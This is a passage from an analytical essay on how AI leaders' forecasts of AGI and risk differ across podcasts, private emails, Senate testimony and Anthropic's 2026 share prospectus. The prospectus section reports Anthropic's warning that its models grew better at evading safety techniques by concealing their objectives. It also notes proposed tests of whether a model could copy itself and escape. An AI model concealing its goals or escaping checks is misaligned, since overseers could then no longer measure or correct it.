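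Some of Altman's recent statements give no date. In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because AI systems were still pursuing tasks that people had set. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December Altman told a podcast run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He seemed to have moved the singularity from the present to the future in under five months, but this drew little attention because the word has no agreed threshold.

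On the December podcast, he also told the investors that governments would need to limit how fast AI improves itself. He wasn't very confident that unrestricted self-improvement would go well for people. These remarks suggest that he wasn't only trying to please people who profit from faster AI.

### Hassabis and the calm of a large company

DeepMind has had no funding rounds since Google bought it in 2014, so Hassabis doesn't need to persuade outside investors that AGI is near. He has still given several dates:

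- In January 2025 he told a podcast that AGI was "probably like 3-5 years away", as jessicata records. That means 2028 to 2030.
- In March 2025 he told reporters in London that it would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035.
- In May 2025, on stage at Google's developer conference, he said just after 2030. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said just before.
- In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade.

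The first two forecasts were made only two months apart and barely overlap, although the laboratory's funding and owner did not change in between. He may hold a wide range of dates around 2030 and describe different parts of it on different days.

Hassabis's definition of AGI explains some of the difference between his forecasts and those of other executives. He requires a system that can invent scientific ideas, such as general relativity from what Einstein knew then, or "a new Riemann hypothesis". Proving the existing Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough, because a person thought of it. Amodei's definition requires a system as intelligent as a Nobel Prize winner, but the system doesn't have to produce anything on the scale of relativity.

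Hassabis also had a technical reason to expect a longer wait. According to VandeHei, he was deeply sceptical that making models larger would keep working as well as Altman and Amodei believed. Researchers who think progress requires new ideas as well as bigger computers will usually predict a later date, regardless of who funds them.

The forecasts of Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, are a better test of whether funding matters. At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was a young company funded by investors, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mean of 2028. In 2025, after more than a decade at Google, he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, and remarked that this was now three years away. He had much less incentive to impress investors by then, but his forecast had not visibly changed.

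However, a large company can gain from sounding calm. Google already has billions of users and a very profitable advertising business, so it has little to gain from customers, staff or regulators expecting an upheaval in two years. DeepMind also started behind OpenAI in chatbots, and a laboratory that is behind would like people to think the race has a long way to go. If Hassabis had given shorter dates than Altman, a critic could also have found a motive for that in the need to catch up, which is the weakness Scott Alexander saw in arguments from motive.

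Altman's "probably" by January 2029 and Hassabis's even chance by the end of 2030 are about two years apart, so there may not be much difference to explain. University researchers' forecasts can be much later. Fortune (2025) reported that Kristian Kersting, a German computer scientist, thought computers would take "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. He was more worried about harms from existing AI, such as discrimination.

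### Hinton and the radiologists

In October 2016 Hinton spoke in Toronto at a conference on the business of AI, organised by a university programme for start-ups. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

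He added that it might take ten years, which people who quote him usually leave out. His main forecast therefore has a deadline of October 2021, and his fallback October 2026. He also said he had told a hospital the same thing and that it was poorly received. If so, the business audience didn't prompt the forecast, since he had already given it to the people with the most reason to object.

Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would perform, and only his advice was about jobs. But AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast under "Radiologists obsolete" and grades it by the number of radiologists. By that test he was badly wrong. The number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there was still a serious shortage in 2025.

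AI's performance came closer to what Hinton expected. Karin Dembrower and colleagues ran a breast-screening study at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022, around his five-year deadline. Among about 55,600 women, an AI program working alone flagged 246 cancers and two radiologists working together flagged 250, so the program was roughly as good as the doctors at this task. But radiologists read many other kinds of scan, and AI had no such result for most of them. By mid-2025 the US regulator had authorised more than 900 AI tools for radiology, nearly all to help doctors with specific tasks.

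Suppose a radiologist spends 60% of the week reading scans, and AI halves the time that takes. The same work now takes 70% of the week, so each radiologist can handle about 43% more patients. If doctors respond by ordering 43% more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Hinton's conclusion about training would follow only if reading images were nearly the whole job and demand for scans stayed flat.

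In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defense of his forecast, but not of his advice. A doctor who started training in the United States in 2016 would have qualified around 2021, during a shortage. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would have been worse and patients would have suffered.

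Hinton had less to gain from his forecast than Altman or Hassabis had from theirs, and his was the most clearly mistaken. Despite his expertise in neural networks, he didn't know much about radiologists' daily work, and disclosing his financial interests would not have shown the audience that.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, went to trial in 2026 and produced emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such documents could show whether the founders predicted different dates in private than in public, but most of these are about who would control the company and how to pay for it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* highlights Musk's part in drafting the mission and a supercomputer from Nvidia, and the November 2017 diary entry that OpenAI discusses is about the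 company's structure.

In the earliest email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a forum user's compilation, Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He did not predict when AI would be developed, which is typical of the emails in the compilation.

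One email in the archive contains dated forecasts. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent it to Musk and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman on 12 July 2017 to discuss what it would take to build AGI.

| Sutskever's forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not by late 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | 2026, for neural networks |
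| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | About 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots, though not good enough to pass the Turing test | July 2020 | 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Enough computing power for a chance of AGI, then two to four years to find the method | July 2023 to July 2025, at the earliest | No agreed AGI by then |

Sutskever reasoned that researchers make breakthroughs with experiments that take about a week, and that the hardware for these experiments would become ten times faster each year for four or five years. He admitted that several key ideas were missing, but expected people to find them once computers were fast enough. He missed all four of the three-year deadlines, by anywhere from two years to six or more, although he was right that computing power was important.

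OpenAI was much vaguer in public. Its founders wrote in their December 2015 launch announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and in April 2018 the company called the timeline to AGI uncertain. So at least one founder was bolder in private than the organisation was in public, which is the opposite of what the theory of hype predicts but consistent with Alexander's account of people who kept short timelines to themselves.

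Although the email was private, Sutskever still had incentives when he wrote it. Musk was OpenAI's most important donor, and Sutskever went on to ask for a computing cluster about eight times as large. According to OpenAI (2024), the company had realised early in the year of the email that AGI would need billions of dollars. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others as a non-profit, and quotes a later email in which Musk wrote "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it". A short timeline was Sutskever's best argument for the money. He may well have believed it too, but we could only tell from a forecast he wrote for himself alone.

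## Testimony and written submissions to the US government since 2016

Congress can fund AI research, regulate it or leave it alone, so a company's witness has a lot to gain or lose at a hearing. Witnesses also have less control over the conversation than on a friendly podcast. They submit a prepared text, read a short version aloud, and then answer legislators who may be hostile or raise other subjects, such as whether an AI company owes money to the country singer Garth Brooks.

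### What the law requires of a witness

The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, and Altman and Amodei both testified there under oath in 2023. A witness who says something important under oath without believing it commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. Another federal law sets the same maximum for knowingly false statements to the government, and it can cover unsworn testimony and written submissions.

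Both crimes depend on what the speaker believed, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong carries no penalty, much as with Musk's forecasts to investors. Statements about the present are again riskier. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman in 2023 whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, which anyone with the right documents could check.

Witnesses can also leave things out. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. When a lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The court held that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. In the same way, a witness who would rather not give a date for AGI can answer a slightly different question, and it is up to the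 legislators to notice and ask again.

### Brockman's testimony in 2016 and 2018

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave no date for AGI when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2016. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he warned that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades" and asked for better measurements, so that officials could tell progress from hype. He also wanted more money for basic research, citing evidence that the best level was two to four times actual spending. The other scientists on the panel also wanted more federal research money, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). As in the translation hearings of 1960, witnesses could ask for research money without promising quick results.

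Brockman was bolder in June 2018, when he told two House subcommittees in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that AGI might come sooner than people commonly believed. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was that the computing power used for the largest AI models had been doubling every 3.5 months, and he expected substantial increases every year for at least five more years. He didn't know whether this would be enough for AGI and thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction". He asked governments to measure AI progress and to start coordinating internationally.

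Brockman was equally noncommittal with the press. When VentureBeat (2018) asked him that week how far away human-level AI was, he objected to the question's framing and said researchers were "in a bit of a fog".

Brockman's testimony looks more guarded beside a private email from eleven months earlier, in which Ilya Sutskever told him and Musk that tenfold yearly growth in computing speed could make AGI possible from 2023. The doubling every 3.5 months that Brockman described to Congress is about elevenfold growth a year, over a similar period. He gave legislators much the same premises as the email but not its conclusion. He may have disagreed with Sutskever about what the computers would achieve. Still, legislators who heard "sooner than commonly believed" could not have known that OpenAI's chief scientist had privately given specific years.

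### Altman and his worst fear

In *What OpenAI’s Sam Altman Should Say at the Senate AI Hearing*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, expected Altman's first Senate hearing to be heavy on "doomerism". But at the hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman was milder than he had been elsewhere. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how the discussion moved away from the most direct question of the day.

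Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman gave an optimistic answer about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared most that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

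When Sam Altman testified at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply and didn't mention extinction. Four months earlier he had told an interviewer that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and two weeks after the hearing he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The omission was partly due to how Blumenthal framed the question.

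Altman gave a vaguer timeline in the Senate than on OpenAI's website, though the two statements are compatible. He told senators that AGI "may take a long time" and added that he wasn't sure. Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote on the website that AI might conceivably exceed experts' skill in most fields within ten years. The only figure for AGI at the hearing came from Marcus, who said "maybe let's say it's 50 years" while complaining about media hype.

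Altman gave no date, but he asked for a new agency to license AI models above some level of capability, with the power to take licences away. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that licensing could work, he said he wanted it for models approaching AGI, not for the models of 2023.

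### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people carry out biological attacks. He said that some of the necessary knowledge was missing from textbooks and Google, and that models at the time could supply parts of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it unless safeguards were put in place.

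Amodei based his case for fast progress on three trends multiplied together. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these trends make training 6 to 20 times more powerful each year, or 32 to 8,000 times after two to three years. That range is very wide, and the calculation doesn't show how much power a model needs to fill in the missing knowledge. For that, Amodei relied on the experts' tests and on the improvement from older models to newer ones.

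*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records his spoken testimony to senators. His confidence varied during the afternoon, and again when he discussed the testimony on the Dwarkesh Podcast about a week later.

| Where he said it | When | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | In 2 to 3 years | "A substantial risk", without safeguards |
| Answer to Blumenthal | In 2 to 3 years | "Likely" |
| Final advice to senators | 2025 or 2026 | Also "some chance of 2024" |
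| Podcast | In 2 or 3 years | "Could be 50-50" |

The prepared text was the most careful version he gave the Senate, and he gave odds only on the podcast. He was telling senators when to have rules ready, so the earliest dates were relevant even though he introduced them with the words "to focus people's minds", which sounds like an admission that he chose them for their effect. Someone planning for a danger should pay attention to the earliest plausible date, because rules that arrive after the danger are too late.

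Amodei also made a bolder forecast in his testimony than on the podcast. He wrote to the senators that within two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across many sciences and cause a technological revolution. On the podcast, his main forecast for those years was human-level conversation, a prediction that doesn't appear in the testimony.

He avoided giving a date for AI that acts on its own, which he thought could, in the extreme case, threaten humanity as a whole. He said at one point that it might not take "a whole lot more" than two to three years, and at another that it would come an "unspecified period" later.

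Other people then shortened the forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the hearing that human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. Blumenthal summarized the witnesses as all agreeing that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio said he agreed about the timeline, but repeated that it might take a couple of decades. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence. He said nothing so definite in the transcript, and the claim is closer to Bengio's.

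Amodei's biological forecast has partly held up. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people with only basic training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July. Both decisions came within two years of the hearing, slightly earlier than he had forecast. But these precautions don't prove that a model could fill in every gap, and Amodei's own company took one of them. The absence of an attack wouldn't refute his forecast, which was about what AI could do without safeguards.

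In early 2026 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a large error for a forecast of two to three years, though it would be modest for a twenty-year one. Scientific insight, for example, arrived a little late, as AI's most famous mathematical results came in autumn 2026, a few months after his forecast period ended.

### Submissions and testimony in 2025

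On 6 March 2025, Anthropic responded to the White House science office's request for ideas on AI policy. It forecast powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, slightly earlier than the forecast Amodei gave in person four days later. The company asked the government to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports, and help build 50 gigawatts of new power supply for AI by 2027. The near date strengthened the case for all three requests, and Anthropic would have benefited directly from the new power supply.

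Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar date to a House committee on competition with China in June 2025. He said the company expected truly transformative technology around the end of 2026, and that Congress needed to act nationally. Seven weeks earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had published an interview in which Clark said he expected AI to bring American economic growth of only about 3% to 5% a year. The two predictions are consistent if Clark, like Amodei, expected businesses to adopt AI slowly. But a legislator who heard only the word "transformative" might have expected a much more sudden change.

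Clark had also testified seven years earlier, in April 2018, when he worked for OpenAI. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) covers three main subjects, one of which is the measurement and forecasting of AI.

| Witness or company | Forecast | Main requests | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2016 | No date for AGI | Research money, measurement | Nothing to score |
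| Brockman, 2018 | Much more computing power each year until at least 2023 | Measurement, international coordination | True |
| Altman, May 2023 | AGI "may take a long time" | Licensing, safety tests, audits | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk of AI filling the gaps in biological knowledge by 2025 or 2026 | Compulsory tests, secure supply chain, money for measurement | Partly supported |
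| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Tests, export controls, power supply | Undecided |
| Clark, June 2025 | Transformative AI around the end of 2026 | Federal safety rules, export controls | Undecided |

### Whether witnesses exaggerate the danger

Critics often argue that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out competitors. Such rules could keep competitors out even if they applied to every company. Suppose a licence requires $20 million of safety tests. That adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 20% to the cost of a challenger's $100 million model. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to build the largest models, including his own. That would spare small companies at first, but a challenger would need a licence as soon as its models became good enough to compete.

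The requests tended to suit the companies making them. IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, opposed the new agency Altman proposed. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Amodei warned that releasing ever larger models for anyone to download was "a very dangerous path", at a time when Meta was giving away models that competed with Anthropic's.

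Altman's testimony is a poor example of exaggeration. If he had wanted to frighten senators into creating a licensing agency, he could have repeated his January remark about everyone dying and given the ten-year figure he published six days after testifying.

Amodei fits the accusation somewhat better, because he was surer of the biological danger when speaking to senators than on the podcast. He also had a history of early warnings. He was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Patel told him that this fear now looked laughable. Amodei replied that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had wanted to establish a habit of caution.

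But Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were professors who weren't selling a chatbot, and they asked for measures at least as strict. Russell wanted the government to take models off the market if they broke safety rules, and Bengio agreed with Amodei about the danger of releasing large models. Amodei also wrote that strict testing might substantially slow AI development, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". A commercial motive may explain which rules he emphasised, but his concern can be explained without one.

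### Altman's change of mind about licensing

The opposite accusation is that witnesses play down the danger to avoid rules. In 2023 Altman played down the danger but still asked for rules, which fits neither accusation. He risked little by asking, since Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would pass sweeping rules. The EU was a harder test of his support for rules because it was about to legislate. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would stop operating there if it couldn't, a threat he withdrew within days.

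Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. He told senators that poorly designed rules must not slow American AI down, and Fortune (2025) described his audience as largely friendly and deferential. Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance, as Cruz thought Europe did. Altman said it would be disastrous, although he had proposed a form of advance approval in 2023.

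He had already explained the change at the TED conference that April. He said he had learned more about how the government works and no longer thought a licensing agency was quite the right proposal, though he still wanted some form of outside safety testing. That explanation is plausible, but competition had also increased. A licence that might have protected OpenAI's lead in 2023 could have slowed the company down in 2025, when Chinese and American rivals had nearly caught up.

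The two committees also had different priorities. In 2023, Blumenthal opened the hearing by regretting that Congress had failed to regulate social media, and Altman proposed creating a regulator for AI. The 2025 hearing was about how to beat China, and Altman argued for moving quickly. He may have adapted to his audience, or his opinions may have changed along with American politics, as many people's did.

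His forecasts make the change harder to explain. He had told Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. By January 2025 he was telling a magazine that AGI would probably arrive within four years, so if his policy had depended mainly on his timeline, he should have wanted the agency more than he did in 2023. He could still have believed in the danger and thought that losing to China would be worse.

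## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus: forecasts under legal liability

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has less room for honest mistakes than a witness before Congress, who commits no crime by giving a sincere but mistaken forecast. US law requires the company to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks to investors.

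Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

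### What buyers can sue over

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if its registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important false statement or misled readers by omitting an important fact. Unlike Tesla's shareholders, who had to show that Musk meant to deceive them or was reckless, Anthropic's wouldn't have to show either, and the company couldn't plead an honest mistake. Directors and the executives who sign the statement are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check it. This applies to Amodei, who is chief executive and a director.

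A buyer can claim the price paid per share, up to $83, minus the share's value at the time of the suit. Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering and sued when they were worth $60 each could claim $2,300, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

The 1995 safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which helped protect Musk's forecasts, excludes a company's first public share sale, but that doesn't make the company liable for every wrong forecast. An older SEC rule protects forecasts in filings if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and courts often dismiss claims about forecasts that came with specific warnings. The rule on opinions that helped Musk also applies here. It protects sincere opinions unless the speaker left out facts that undercut them, and the Supreme Court set it out in 2015 in a case about a registration statement.

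Suppose Anthropic had written "We believe powerful AI will arrive in 2027." If 2027 passed without it, investors wouldn't win a lawsuit on that alone, but they would have a much better case if their lawyers found an internal estimate of 2031. The easiest protection is to leave the date out, since no rule requires a company to guess publicly when a technology will arrive. Warnings also protect the company, and investors can hardly complain that the dangers were overstated. A prospectus would therefore probably contain many undated dangers, few dated promises and precise figures about the present, whatever the company believed.

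### Capabilities without dates

Anthropic's warnings about future AI fit that expectation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's concern that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Ortutay reports another warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place.

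None of these warnings includes a date. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the White House in writing that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and it published its prospectus just as that period was beginning. Amodei had also continued to give his own dates during 2026. These statements are compatible. The venue seems to have made Anthropic less precise, but nothing in the warnings indicates that it changed what the company expected.

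Anthropic was more definite about the present than about the future. It wrote that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, and that Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. Investors could sue over a false figure like that much more easily than over a forecast hedged with "could" or "may", which is a good reason to trust the figure more.

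The business plan was perhaps the prospectus's boldest statement about the future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A company doesn't usually plan its business around something it expects to be decades away, so the plan implies a fairly short timeline without giving one. The plan is also in some tension with Amodei's request in September that AI companies slow down. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own initiative, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

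Amodei sounded more hopeful in the roadshow video, which pitched the company to investors before the sale. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully. Buyers can also sue over misleading statements in a roadshow, though a seller who took reasonable care has a defence. Amodei's sentence would be very hard to sue over because he qualified it with "I think", "if" and "can". His September essay, by contrast, had given dates for cures for disease.

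### The length and tone of the warnings

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28%) to risk factors, by Ortutay's count. SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15% at most). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 IPO filing.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how much a company fears its technology. In the same comparison, the section from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400 words, though few people expect quantum computers to escape human control. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, and it also covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

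Anthropic told investors that technology like its own could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company share the concern. It also warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover. Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, and Mills thought much the same.

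Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats controlling AI as a routine engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Nolan and Mills were comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its leaders say elsewhere. The filing was blunter than a normal prospectus about the risk that AI destroys humanity, but vaguer than Amodei, who has put the chance at between 10% and 25%. An investor who reads that AI "could pose" such a risk can't tell whether Amodei thinks the chance is one in a thousand or one in four.

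Liability does little to improve candour about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It also directs attention to investors, because risk factors warn people who might lose money on the shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

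### A safety threshold in five documents

The prospectus came closest to a dated forecast when Anthropic discussed its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version in force since July 2026 requires the company to recognise "dramatically accelerated progress" once two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Automation of that research must also be a plausible cause. Between August and November, readers could find five statements about how close the company was to meeting these conditions.

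| Date in 2026 | Document | Main readers | How close Anthropic was |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Anyone | AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Outside evaluators | Best estimate just under 2, but "plausible" that the true figure was over 2 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the S-1 | Investors | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
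| 5 November | Independent assessment | Anyone | Around 2 on well-specified tasks |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the S-1 | Investors | Threshold met, on expected progress |

The two August versions allow an unusually clean comparison of venues, because the same company described the same research in the same month. The outside evaluator was METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) to calculate what one leading indicator implied, and got 1.97. That is strictly "not yet" 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

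The private version also included Anthropic's view that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording wasn't false, but it left out how near the threshold was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that was too small and poorly framed.

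If Anthropic skewed its public statement in August, it was understating how advanced its AI might be, not hyping it. One possible motive is to avoid the extra safety requirements that come with meeting the threshold. Another is reluctance to raise an alarm at 1.97 after promising to raise it at 2.

Anthropic disclosed more to investors within two weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the "may imminently meet" sentence as new in the first amendment. Eight days later, Anthropic reported in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not to anything it had observed in current models.

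Liability may have contributed to this change. The Ninth Circuit held in a 2021 case about Google's parent, Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. After METR published its assessment on 5 November, leaving "may imminently meet" in a document about to take effect would have been uncomfortable. But Anthropic had reviewed METR's text for confidential material before publication, so it probably knew the conclusions when it wrote those words, and the order of events doesn't prove what caused the change.

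The admission doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share sale either. In the amendment of 10 November, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, to raise about $61 billion at the middle of that range. It sold 980 million at $83. Investors may have had other reasons for their enthusiasm, but AI that speeds up its own development is a selling point as well as a hazard, so the disclosure wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interest.

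### What METR found

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves.

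Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was a composite score from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Uncertainty in the models' scores gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the tasks' difficulty gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores implied, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

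METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This arrangement is better than the forecasts with secret reasons that Jessica Taylor complained about in 2019, because people who don't work for Anthropic had seen the evidence and could publish a conclusion, though readers still had to take METR's word for it.

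AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR had offered it as a judgement about what wouldn't surprise them.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Two weeks before the company sold its shares, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that he agreed with many of the conclusions of METR, an outside critic, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

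In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, showed that this figure and METR's factor of 2 could both be right. Suppose extra computing power normally supplies 40% of AI progress and better algorithms 60%. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of how fast researchers work, so they have to work about seven times as fast. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

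Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold on observed progress, but Anthropic said it had met the threshold only on expected progress. They may have disagreed because of the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average over 19 months, while the policy specifies the fastest sustained period before AI was much help. If progress in that period was 20% faster than METR's average, a speed-up of 1.9 on METR's measure is only about 1.6 on the policy's. Anthropic could then be right that it hadn't observed a doubling, even though everybody agreed on the data.

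Cotra also wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, she estimated that transformative AI was about thirty years away. Because she has no AI product to sell, her change of mind is better evidence than a chief executive's would be, but the trend she extrapolated from has wide error bars.

### What Anthropic's spending reveals

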